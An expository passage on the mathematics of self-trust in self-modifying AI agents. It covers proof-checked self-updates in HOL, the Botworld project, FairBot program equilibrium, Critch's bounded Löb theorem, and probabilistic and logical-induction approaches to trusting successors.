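Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate this with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. In the simplest design, an update must come with a proof that it won't overwrite the file before the next replacement, and the system checks that the code for approving updates is unchanged or has been removed. The designers need to establish only once that the proof checker works and that its logic is trustworthy. This design resembles the divided rule from the 2013 discussion, which let an agent build only successors that follow the same rule.

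A more flexible system could also change how it approves updates. It then needs a proof that the whole new version is safe, including any updates that version will permit. Let v₀ be the first version, and suppose it installs an update v only if it has a proof in HOL that, for every t, I(t) implies Safe(t, v). The designers can verify v₀ as follows.

1. They check that v₀ itself never overwrites the file, leaving aside what happens after a replacement. This gives Safe(0, v₀).
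2. They now consider t+1 updates and assume I(t+1). Let v be any update that v₀ might install.
3. By the design of v₀, HOL has a proof that I(t) implies Safe(t, v) for every t.
4. By the theorem about model polymorphism, I(t+1) implies Safe(t, v), so v is safe for t further updates.
5. The replacement of v₀ by v uses up one update, so v₀ is safe for t+1 updates.

The designers have therefore proved that, for every t, I(t) implies Safe(t, v₀), which is what v₀ requires of its own updates. A new version with the same approval rule can pass by the same argument, and so can the version after it. Relying on the proof in step 4 requires one more cardinal than the proof assumed, but one update has already happened, so the two counts still match. The designers do not need to know what any update will contain.

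To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the designers must also accept I(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this assumption holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal so large that it has as many inaccessible cardinals below it as it has members. Set theorists often work with Mahlo cardinals, but a software engineer might find it odd to rely on them for the safety of a file.

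For this goal, it is enough to hold the weaker belief that adding I(t) to HOL for every t does not produce a contradiction. As in Fallenstein's sound list, consistency is enough when the goal is to avoid harm, because a finite record of the run would show any overwriting of the file.

The designers cannot give the operating system the extra assumption by making it an axiom of the logic that all versions share, because the theorem about trust would no longer cover that logic and the designers would need still larger cardinals. So the software has the same limitation as T(κ), and the versions themselves can prove safety only for as many updates as there are inaccessible cardinals.

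The theorem prover Milawa already let users replace its entire proof checker. It required a proof that the new checker would accept only statements the old one could prove, a condition that also appears in 2026 work on self-modifying programs. Wei Dai had suggested something close to this on SL4 around 2004. Fallenstein and Kumar proposed that a version of HOL could instead require a proof that everything the new checker accepts is true. The new checker could then prove more than the old one, which Milawa's rule does not allow.

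### What the external reviewer found

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked an outside expert and two of its own advisers to assess the paper. The advisers doubted that the problem would matter for real AI systems. The expert's report appears in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

The reviewer pointed out that logicians had long known that a system needs some sort of layering to check its own proofs. Bruno Barras had already used inaccessible cardinals to do this with Coq, another proof assistant. The reviewer judged the connection with self-updating software to be new, along with the first working machinery for many layers of such reasoning in a general-purpose logic. As far as the reviewer knew, no earlier system could reason about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth.

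By a rough estimate, 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. It required knowledge of mathematical logic and skill in building software, and few people have both at the level needed. The reviewer thought universities could train a few more such people each year but mostly steered them towards more fashionable topics. Someone with the right background could do the programming in well under a year of full-time work, though the design decisions were harder to predict.

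The reviewer also named two gaps:

- Fallenstein and Kumar had used self-updating programs as motivation but had not worked through a case study of one. The method might fail at a larger scale in ways that nobody could foresee.
- They did not seem to have an executable proof checker inside HOL. They had defined what counts as a proof, but the operating system in their example would also need a program that takes a proof and checks it, and it would have to reason about that program.

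The operating system therefore remained an illustration. The reviewer recommended funding further work, preferably on one specific program whose benefits would be clear to expert programmers who had never used a proof assistant.

### The follow-on project

Kumar and Fallenstein had already begun a project of this kind with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Kumar, 2016) lists the recommended amount as $36,750 and describes the aim as building a toy model of agents that reason about their own modifications. Kumar hoped the project would also encourage the builders of proof assistants to support such reasoning.

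The setting was Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots. The task was to construct a robot that could turn itself into a provably safe robot with the same overall design. The first robot would have an untrusted suggester and a verifier that checks the suggester's proofs, like the agents in Fallenstein and Soares's work on the procrastination paradox. Here the suggester could propose a new program for the robot as well as an action.

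In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (September 2016), Soares agreed with the reviewer about both gaps and reported that the follow-on project had been "slow going". It had run into many practical snags, and HOL itself needed further development. He said MIRI wanted the project to test the theory by writing it in code, and to draw the verification community towards tools for self-modifying systems.

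By January 2017 the team had formalised Botworld, designed the suggester and verifier, and proved part of the design correct. One of the two main difficulties Kumar and Fallenstein described was that the robot has to run a suggester that may change. The robots' programs were in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Researchers were still working out how a verified CakeML program could execute new code while running, so the team copied the suggester's code into the robot's program beforehand.

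The other difficulty was scale, because a suggester's proof has to include definitions of Botworld, the robot's goal and the machinery for model polymorphism, all inside the inner copy of the logic. The running time of the 2015 software grew faster than the number of definitions, so the team started on a replacement that takes as many definitions as possible as axioms instead of deriving them.

Kumar estimated that the robot would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 person-years that had gone into the tools it depended on. The external reviewer had guessed that the 2015 software took less than one person-year. The project's aim had changed from building the robot to finding out how far existing theorem provers were from making it possible.

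The robot was still unfinished in March 2019, when Kumar, by then at DeepMind, discussed the project in an interview. He called the attempt to prove a theorem about several steps of self-reflection a "massive undertaking" (Creighton, 2019, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*). The team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what the proof and a prototype would require. Kumar also suggested that logical inductors, a probabilistic approach from MIRI, might solve the problem instead.

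In 2020 Oskar Abrahamsson published a verified proof checker for higher-order logic, written as functions inside HOL4. This was the kind of component that the reviewer had found missing. Kumar and Fallenstein had needed a theorem prover called Candle for the robot, but it was still in progress in 2017. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists Abrahamsson's checker among the steps towards Candle and dates the main Candle paper to 2022.

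## Löb's theorem for agents with limited proof search, 2014 to 2019

A real computer can store only proofs up to a certain length, and it must stop searching at some point. The agents in the 2013 model have no such limit. When A1 asks whether A0's theory could ever prove something false, it has to consider proofs of every length, and the box in Löb's theorem also covers proofs of every length. The players in Professor Quirrell's game did have a limit, but Fallenstein made it so large that it did not affect the argument. A natural objection is that the obstacle comes from assuming unlimited resources, and that two agents that search only for proofs of up to a billion characters could trust each other without difficulty.

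Infinity produces similar oddities elsewhere. Andrew Critch, a research fellow at MIRI, gave two examples in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*. Only an infinite set can be the same size as a part of itself, and only an infinitely detailed picture can contain a smaller copy of the whole picture. Perhaps only an infinite reasoner can contain a model of itself complete enough for Löb's theorem to apply.

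Critch tested this on programs that read each other's source code before playing a game, not on agents that build successors. Löb's theorem visibly affects what such programs do.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Whatever the opponent does, defecting raises a player's own score by one point and lowers the opponent's by two. Two players who care only about their own points will therefore both defect and get 1 point each.

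The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates exactly when the opponent's code is identical to its own. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different program. Two copies of the Howard–McAfee program form such a pair, and they cooperate.

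This cooperation is fragile, because even adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. The program recognises copies of itself by quining, as some of the early solutions to Quirrell's game did. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky, 2014) describes programs that decide whether to cooperate by using proofs about their opponent instead of simulating it. According to LaVictoire, the work was one of three projects to come out of MIRI's April 2013 workshop. The simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

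If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot can be exploited if it uses an unsound theory instead, such as PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. An opponent that cooperates only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in PA will always defect, but the unsound theory proves that the opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets nothing.

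### Why two FairBots cooperate

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their proof searches are long enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This is surprising because neither is instructed to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail, which would make both programs defect. Critch later reported that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict the outcome got it wrong at first, as he had himself.

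The two FairBots cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev had proved in an unpublished draft. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The box means "provable in PA", and PA proves each of the following lines.

1. □A → B. If PA proves that the first FairBot cooperates, the second one cooperates.
2. □B → A. The same holds the other way round.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each.
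4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from the first three lines.
5. A and B. Line 4 has the form required by Löb's theorem, which gives the conclusion.

The argument depends only on what the two programs do, so the programs can be written in different languages. They can even use different theories, as long as both theories contain enough arithmetic for the proof.

Barasz and colleagues explain that two copies of FairBot cooperate, even though mutual defection seems just as consistent, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. A program with the opposite rule, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, looks friendlier than FairBot, but two copies of it defect. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

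Critch's own example, IndignationBot, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and otherwise cooperates. It defects even against CooperateBot, which never defects. A proof that IndignationBot defects against CooperateBot would refute "I cooperate", and a conditional with a refuted first half is provable. Such a proof would therefore make IndignationBot defect, so by Löb's theorem it does defect.

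FairBot's own weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 points, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues compare this to infecting friends with a cold virus to repay it for not mutating into something that causes serious illness. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

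PrudentBot searches for the second proof in a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the stronger theory because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. This follows from the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. With the stronger theory, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and it defects against CooperateBot.

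### Why a fixed limit breaks the argument

No computer could run FairBot as defined. If the opponent's cooperation cannot be proved, FairBot must determine that no proof exists, and no program can do this for arbitrary statements. Critch's main complaint about the 2014 paper was that its agents are mathematical functions rather than algorithms.

Barasz and colleagues had already written that versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length were well known among logicians, and that all their theorems would hold for programs with suitable limits. Several people told Critch they expected the same, but he recalls in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He was suspicious, since a result that nobody has written up may be hard to write up, possibly because it is false.

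Löb's theorem does not directly apply to a FairBot that searches only for proofs of at most 10^100 characters. By definition, this FairBot cooperates with its copy if there is a proof within that limit that it does. The theorem requires that it cooperate if there is a proof of any length, which the definition does not guarantee because the proof might be too long for the program to find.

Löb's theorem fails if "provable" is replaced with "provable within a fixed length". For a fixed number N, let □_N φ mean "φ has a proof in PA of at most N characters". PA proves □_N φ → φ for every sentence φ, true or false, because there are only finitely many texts of at most N characters to check. If one of them is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and so proves the conditional. If none is, PA proves that none is, and so proves the conditional because its first half is false. If Löb's theorem held with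 the fixed limit, PA would then prove every φ, including 0 = 1.

The objection about unlimited resources is partly right, because for any particular limit on proof length, a theory can prove that its own proofs within that limit are reliable. It remained unclear whether two limited FairBots would cooperate, and whether this kind of trust was useful to an agent that was itself limited.

### The theorem with a variable limit

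Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, solved the problem by making the limit on proof search a variable. A single proof must then cover every value of the limit, so checking all the candidate proofs for one value is no longer enough.

The length of a proof is measured in characters rather than lines, since a three-line proof might contain a line too long for any computer. The proof system, S, can be PA with binary notation for numbers and with abbreviations. In binary, the number k takes up about lg k characters, where lg k is the logarithm of k to base 2. The traditional notation for PA writes 5 as "the successor of the successor of…" down to zero, so nobody could write out 10^100 in it. Abbreviations allow a long number to appear in full only once.

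The theorem also depends on the cost of proving that a proof exists. Suppose φ has a proof of at most k characters. Then S can prove □_k φ by writing out the code of that proof and checking it. This second proof is usually longer than the first. A function E gives an upper limit on its length, so that if φ has a proof of at most k characters, □_k φ has one of at most E(k). S also has to prove this about itself, which gives the bounded form of internal necessitation:

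□_k φ → □_E(k) □_k φ.

With these definitions, the August 2016 revision of Critch's preprint states the result as follows.

**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function with f(k) ≻ E(O(lg k)). If S proves "for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then there is a number k̂ such that S proves "for every k greater than k̂, p(k)".

The condition on f means that for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of E(c·lg k). The limit must be large enough to allow a proof that there is a proof whose length is proportional to the number of digits in k.

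For example, let f(k) be k and take k = 10^100, which has 333 binary digits. Three thousand times 333 is about a million. If E(n) is n³, proving that a million-character proof exists takes up to 10^18 characters, far below the limit of 10^100. If E(n) were 2^n, it could take 2^1,000,000 characters, far above the limit, and increasing k would not help. The theorem therefore requires a proof system in which proofs about proofs are not too long. A sensibly designed system can meet this condition, because the number of steps needed to check a proof grows only as a power of the proof's length.

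Critch (2019) published the result as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, where Löb's own paper had appeared in 1955. Critch presents the theorem as a result about formal verification software and theorem provers, and as a tool for game theory.

### How the proof keeps track of length

The proof follows Löb's original argument but must count characters at each step. It uses a second limit, g(k), which grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The proof assumes that S proves, for every k, that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

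1. For every k, ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)). A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with variables supplies the formula ψ.
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Combining it with line 1 for this k gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), which is only slightly longer.
3. The statement □_g(k) ψ(k) also has a proof, of at most E(g(k)) characters.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give a proof of p(k). If k is large enough, its length is below f(k).
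5. By the supposition of the theorem, p(k) is then true. So for all large k, □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k).
6. Line 5 is the right-hand side of line 1, so ψ(k) holds for all large k.
7. Lines 1 to 6 make up one proof with a fixed length. To apply it to a particular k, we only have to add some text that mentions k, with a length proportional to lg k. Since g(k) grows faster than this, ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters for all large k.
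8. Lines 5 and 7 give p(k) for all large k.

Line 7 shows why the limit has to be a variable. One fixed text proves ψ(k) for all large k, and the permitted length keeps growing with k, so the text eventually fits. The version of the theorem with a fixed limit N fails because the proof of the supposition might itself be longer than N, as it is when PA checks every possible text.

These steps take place within S, so S must be able to prove that f grows fast enough; it is not sufficient for this to be true. Let p(k) be "no number up to k encodes a contradiction in S", and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise. If S is consistent, f(k) is always k. S can prove the supposition of the theorem for these choices, because either p(k) is true, or f(k) is 0 and no proof is that short. If the theorem applied, S would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The theorem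 does not apply because S cannot prove that this f keeps growing. The ordinary function f(k) = k does not have this problem.

### Two FairBots with limits

Let FairBot_k be the version of FairBot that searches for proofs of at most k characters, and let p(k) be the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself. The program's definition lets S prove that for every k, □_k p(k) → p(k). If E grows like a power, f(k) = k satisfies the growth condition, and the theorem then gives a number k̂ such that S proves p(k) for every k greater than k̂.

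The proof that a particular FairBot_k finds is therefore the general proof with some extra text about k. It can be far shorter than k and still be hard to find. A program that tries every text in order, with an alphabet of 100 symbols, would need up to 100^1,000 attempts to find a proof of 1,000 characters. Limited FairBots are algorithms that always stop, but nobody could run this search in practice.

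The FairBot design needs a small change when two FairBots have different limits. If the first can write only 1,000 characters and the second has a limit that is a million digits long, the first cannot write down the second's code, let alone prove anything about it. Critch therefore allows each program some extra characters, depending on the length of the opponent's code. He calls an agent "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof within this extended limit that its opponent cooperates, where G is the function that sets the extra allowance. If G grows fast enough and the proof system meets its conditions, any two G-fair agents, however different in other ways, cooperate with each other once both their limits are large enough.

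IndignationBot also still defects against CooperateBot when the limit on its proof search is large enough, so the strange behaviour of these programs does not come from unlimited resources.

Logicians had already studied proofs of limited length. In the 1980s, Pavel Pudlák investigated how long a proof must be to show that a theory has no proof of a contradiction in n symbols or fewer. Critch thought he could have given a fairly quick proof by citing this work, except that the code of his agents often refers to the length of the proofs about them. Most of his effort went into handling this complication.

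### Stevens's objection about nonstandard numbers

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (July 2016), Stevens questioned whether the result applied to real programs. He credited the objection to Miëtek Bak, who had also questioned the need for Peano arithmetic in the tiling problem, and to John Aspden, who had made Bak clarify the objection. Stevens accepted that the theorem might be true and its proof correct.

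The objection uses nonstandard models of PA, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. An agent that reasons in PA cannot tell whether it is working in such a model. If it is, Stevens argued, the threshold k̂ might be one of the extra numbers, and the theorem would then apply only to FairBots with nonstandard limits. The "proofs" might also have nonstandard length, so from our point of view they would never end. Two real FairBots, with ordinary limits, would find no proof and defect.

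The theorem states from outside S that there is a number k̂, and that S then has a proof about all larger numbers. The version Stevens quotes already has this order. So k̂ is an ordinary number, and the proof is an ordinary finite text. The problem would be serious if S merely proved that k̂ exists, because a theory can prove that such a number exists even if no ordinary number fits, as in Herreshoff's list.

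If S is consistent, FairBot_k actually cooperates for every ordinary k above k̂. The program stops after a finite number of steps, so it either cooperates or defects. If it defected, S could prove this from the steps of the calculation. S would then be inconsistent, because it also proves that FairBot_k cooperates. Since the program cooperates only after finding a proof of at most k characters, it must find such a proof.

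Critch's revision of 24 August 2016 does not mention Stevens or nonstandard models, but it leaves k̂ outside the statement that S proves. This already meets the objection, so the journal version needed no correction for it. Nonstandard numbers matter for the growth condition. In the example above, f grows at every ordinary number, but S cannot rule out that f drops to 0 at a nonstandard one.

### Which results still lack a bounded version

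Critch's theorem proves only part of what Barasz and colleagues had claimed in 2014. A 2021 note on their paper states that bounded analogues of its results remain unproved. FairBot's cooperation with itself was no longer in question by then, but the paper also contains a general theory of "modal agents", whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour. One of these agents, PrudentBot, is not G-fair, because it may find a proof that the opponent cooperates and still defect if the opponent fails its second test.

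Some later work avoids the question by using simulation. Caspar Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes an "ε-grounded" FairBot, which cooperates at once with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the result. Each further level of simulation has another chance of stopping, so two such programs do not run for ever. Oesterheld shows that this FairBot cooperates with the proof-based FairBots of Barasz and Critch and, after a minor modification, with PrudentBot. The AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses both approaches and how they fit together.

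*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers a wider range of agents that can see each other's internal rules, including human institutions. Other researchers still use agents with no limit on proof length. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), for instance, defines FairBot this way and derives its cooperation from Löb's original theorem.

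### What the bounded theorem means for a parent and its successor

In the register example, A1 has to rule out that A0 ever finds a proof that 3 times 5 is 12. Suppose A0 considers only proofs of at most k characters. If A1's design is to work for any k, A1 needs a proof that for every k, if there is a proof of at most k characters that 3 times 5 is 12, then 3 times 5 is 12. By the parametric theorem, with f(k) = k, A1's theory would then prove that 3 times 5 is 12 and would be inconsistent. The Löbian obstacle therefore still applies to agents with limited proof search if the parent must use one argument for every limit.

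A parent that knows its successor's exact limit, N, is better off, because its theory proves that no proof of at most N characters leads to a false result about the registers. Proving this by checking every possible text would take more work than A0's entire search, but Pudlák's results show that much shorter proofs exist, with a length that grows like a power of N.

The parent still needs a longer proof to trust a successor that can search further. The eight steps above also work for a single limit N if the proof of the supposition is short enough. If E(n) is n³, "short enough" means well below the cube root of N. A parent that could prove its trust in N-character proofs with a proof that short could also prove that 3 times 5 is 12. For a successor with a limit of 10^18 characters, the parent's proof must therefore have roughly a million characters or more. A parent that can write only a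 million characters cannot approve a successor with a limit much larger than 10^18 in this way, yet a self-improving AI would presumably want successors that can search further than it can. The theorem does not settle whether a parent could write such a proof for a successor with exactly its own limit.

Löb's theorem helps FairBot but obstructs A1, although both need a statement of the form "if there is a proof of φ, then φ". FairBot makes its statement true by cooperating when it finds the proof. A1 cannot make its statement true in this way. No design of A0 can make 3 times 5 equal 12 because a proof of it exists, and in general A0's proof that an action is safe does not cause the action to be safe.

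Two FairBots also never have to accept each other's conclusions without seeing the proofs, because each finds its own proof of what the other will do. Each therefore works out the other's specific action in advance, which the Vingean principle forbids a parent to do with its successor. Critch uses "self-trust" for the belief that whatever we prove is true, and presents Löb's theorem as the reason we cannot soundly prove that belief. His bounded version extends this result to real theorem provers but does not give them another way to trust themselves.

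In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch suggests that the effect might also appear in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning, though he admits that this is much harder to make precise. His proof depends on exact rules of inference and on one fixed argument that applies to every large limit. A system whose beliefs come in degrees may have neither, so the theorem doesn't show whether it would face the same problem.

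## Trust based on probabilities instead of proofs, 2013 to 2025

People rarely demand a proof before they rely on someone. Similarly, A1 might accept a 99.9 percent chance that A0 will write the right numbers in the registers. In April 2013, Armstrong observed that probabilistic reasoning escapes Löb's theorem. But as Demski and colleagues note, he did not go on to show that probabilistic agents would approve their successors, which turned out to be a separate and harder task.

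### A system that knows its own probabilities

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász proposed a system that assigns a probability, P(φ), to every sentence φ of a formal language. The probabilities are coherent. Theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) is always the sum of P(φ and ψ) and P(φ and not ψ). The language also has a symbol for P itself, so the system has beliefs about its own beliefs. The reflection principle connects the two levels for any fractions a and b:

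If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the system gives φ a probability of 50 percent, for example, it is certain that this probability lies between 49 and 51 percent. The principle does not guarantee that the system is certain the probability is exactly 50 percent.

This small imprecision prevents a contradiction. Let G be the sentence "you assign this sentence a probability of less than 30 percent", addressed to the system.

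- Suppose the system gives G 20 percent. It is then certain that the figure is below 30, which is what G states, so it must give G 100 percent.
- Suppose it gives G 40 percent. It is then certain that the figure is above 30, so it must give G zero.
- Suppose it gives G exactly 30 percent. The system is certain that the figure lies between 29 and 31, or between 29.999 and 30.001, but it cannot tell on which side of 30 it falls. It gives 30 percent to "below 30" and 70 percent to "30 or above", and no contradiction follows.

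Only the last case is possible. From outside the system, G is false, since 30 is not less than 30. The system can't detect this because it can't measure its own probabilities with perfect precision. Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a coherent assignment can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once.

By Löb's theorem, a theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T proves φ. This system has no counterpart to that theorem. Suppose it gives φ a probability of 50 percent. It is then certain that φ's probability is below 60 percent, so it is certain that the first half of the conditional "if φ's probability is above 90 percent, then φ is true" is false. That makes it certain of the whole conditional. The system therefore accepts an instance of self-trust for a sentence to which it gives only a 50 percent probability.

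Löb's proof fails at a different step depending on what the box means. If it means "has a probability of at least 90 percent", distribution fails, because 90 percent for "if φ then ψ" and 90 percent for φ guarantee only 80 percent for ψ. If it means "has a probability of exactly 100 percent", internal necessitation fails. For any figure below 100 percent, the system is then certain that the probability is above that figure, but the reflection principle does not make it certain that the probability is exactly 100 percent.

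### Why this was not yet a tiling agent

A1 needs to know whether A0's beliefs will be accurate once A0 has done calculations that A1 has not. The reflection principle doesn't establish this, because it only lets a system know what it believes now. The 2013 result also shows only that suitable probabilities exist. Demski and colleagues point out that the 2013 system is not computationally feasible, so no machine could be built to use it. The 2013 system also came close to reproducing the procrastination paradox.

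Even the system's trust in itself fails at the boundary. If it supposes that its probability for G is below 30 percent, it must conclude that G is certainly true. So it cannot accept the natural rule "if my probability for a sentence is below 30 percent, the sentence is less than 30 percent likely".

MIRI researchers later applied a similar idea to programs. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the same oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite of the answer. Either fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle has to answer yes or no with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 half the time. Fallenstein and others proved in 2015 that such oracles exist. They let agents reason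 about other agents as powerful as themselves, but only by giving every agent access to the outcome of any calculation, including its own. An agent with this access can predict its successor, so it doesn't need the abstract trust that the Vingean principle requires.

### A market in mathematical beliefs

A realistic reasoner does not know every consequence of its beliefs. It may know the rules of arithmetic and still be unsure whether a large number is prime. Classical arguments for using probabilities show that someone with incoherent beliefs will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. They are little help here because, according to Demski and colleagues, they tacitly assume that the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor. A bookmaker who has calculated further can always win, however sensible the bettor's beliefs are.

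In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Critch, Soares and two others replaced this standard with a weaker one, called logical induction. It uses an imaginary market in which traders can buy shares in any mathematical sentence. A share pays 1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 0.6 means a probability of 60 percent. Every day a theorem prover settles a few more sentences, and the prices change. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can carry out in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited sum.

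An algorithm can produce these prices, though it is far too slow for practical use. A logical inductor learns patterns well before it can prove them. It eventually assigns about 10 percent to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, because any other price would let a simple trader profit repeatedly. It also handles sentences like G. For the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 30 percent", restated each day, the price approaches 30 percent.

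### What logical induction proves about self-trust

The theorem about self-trust compares the market's beliefs on day n with those it will have on a later day, f(n). Choose a sentence φₙ and a threshold pₙ for each n, and let Iₙ record whether the later price of φₙ is above the threshold. Iₙ is 0 if that price is at most pₙ, 1 if it exceeds pₙ by more than a small margin δₙ, and in between it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Eₙ is the market's expectation on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Then

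Eₙ(φₙ × Iₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ),

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks towards zero as n increases. The sentences, thresholds and margins must be quick to compute, and so must f(n), in relation to its own size.

Suppose the threshold is 90 percent and today's market gives an even chance that the later price will be clearly above it. Today's market must then give at least about 45 percent to the combination "the later price is above 90 percent and the sentence is true". This means that today's probability for the sentence, given that the later price is above 90 percent, is at least about 90 percent. If today's price for the combination stayed too low, a trader could profit by buying it and then selling the sentence whenever the later price was above 90 percent.

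The margin δₙ is included to handle sentences like G. With a sharp threshold at 30 percent, supposing that the price is at or above the threshold would make such a sentence certainly false. The margin removes this problem by making a price just above 30 percent count very little.

This comes closer to what A1 needs than anything in the 2013 system. The later day can be very remote, for example day 2ⁿ, so the market trusts a version of itself that has done vastly more calculation, without having to work out what that version will conclude. However, every such statement is about the long run. On any particular day the shortfall may be large, and the theorem gives no date by which it will be small. The later reasoner also has to be the same market on a later day. The theorem doesn't cover a successor with different software, or anything the successor does as a result of its beliefs.

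### Diffractor's two attempts

In 2018, Diffractor, a pseudonymous contributor to online forums, published two attempts to turn this trust in beliefs into trust in actions. In the first, from June, an agent chooses between two actions at every step, and a logical inductor estimates the resulting utility, a measure of how good the outcome is. Under certain assumptions, the agent eventually expects its own choices over any fixed number of future steps to do at least as well as a rival program's.

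The result covers only rivals whose moves the agent can work out quickly in advance, so it leaves out most of what the Vingean principle was meant to capture. The restriction to a fixed number of steps is also hard to remove. Each additional step depends on another approximation that becomes accurate only with time. If the agent takes on a new approximation every day but needs 2ᵗ days to learn the t-th, there are always some it has not yet learned. Diffractor compared this to a swimmer who believes that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, but who stays ashore for fear of giving up on the way.

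The second attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (August 2018), covers only a single step, in which the agent selects an action and a successor together to maximise expected utility. Diffractor argued that such an agent will always choose a successor of the same kind if four conditions hold.

- "I will take some action" has the same expected utility as the particular action that the agent will in fact take. This can fail in a game against a perfect predictor who wins by guessing heads or tails correctly. An agent that recalculates past rounds as if only its own choice had been different may value heads at 0.5 and tails at 0.5, yet value "whatever I choose" at 0.
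- The environment is fair. It rewards or penalises the agent's actions, whatever method the agent used to choose them.
- The agent can work out what a rival policy would do next. Suppose a reward depends on performing a dance whose steps the agent only half remembers, and another program knows them. If the agent can compute the program's next move, it can copy that move. If it can't, handing over control may be the better choice.
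- The agent trusts its later expectations, even on the supposition that it takes a particular action.

If a rival successor looked better, a later maximiser could copy its next move and choose again at the following step, so the agent would lose nothing by remaining a maximiser. Because of the trust condition, the present agent can draw the same conclusion as the later one.

Diffractor called the proof unsatisfactory. It uses exact equalities, while a logical inductor satisfies the corresponding properties only in the limit. Another difficulty is exploration, in which an agent occasionally tries an action it does not think best. Exploration breaks the proof because the later agent would no longer be sure to pick the best action. But without exploration, the agent may have no sensible estimate of what would happen if it took an action it never takes.

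One reader also objected in the comments that the fourth condition was unreasonable, because a logical inductor doesn't become certain of every true sentence. Diffractor replied that the condition was needed only for sentences whose truth the later agent would already have learned, such as which action it had taken, but admitted to being less confident of the general version than before. Whether logical inductors satisfy the condition was left open.

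### Reasons that fall short of proof

Mathematicians often have good reason to believe things they can't prove. A number near 10,000 has roughly a one in ten chance of being prime, so multiplying gives about a one in a hundred chance that two such numbers that differ by 2 are both prime. The estimate goes up if someone then points out that when the first is an odd prime, the second is also odd. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a program that would reason this way, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess that further arguments can change.

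In an appendix, they ask what it would mean for such an estimator to trust itself. Suppose it learns that there is an argument for X being large, but does not see it. If it trusts itself, this alone should raise its estimate of X. They write that Löb's theorem and similar obstructions "don't seem to apply". The estimator would treat the argument's existence as a reason to believe that X is large, without giving a high probability to the general statement "if there is such an argument, then X is large". Löb's theorem requires a statement of that form.

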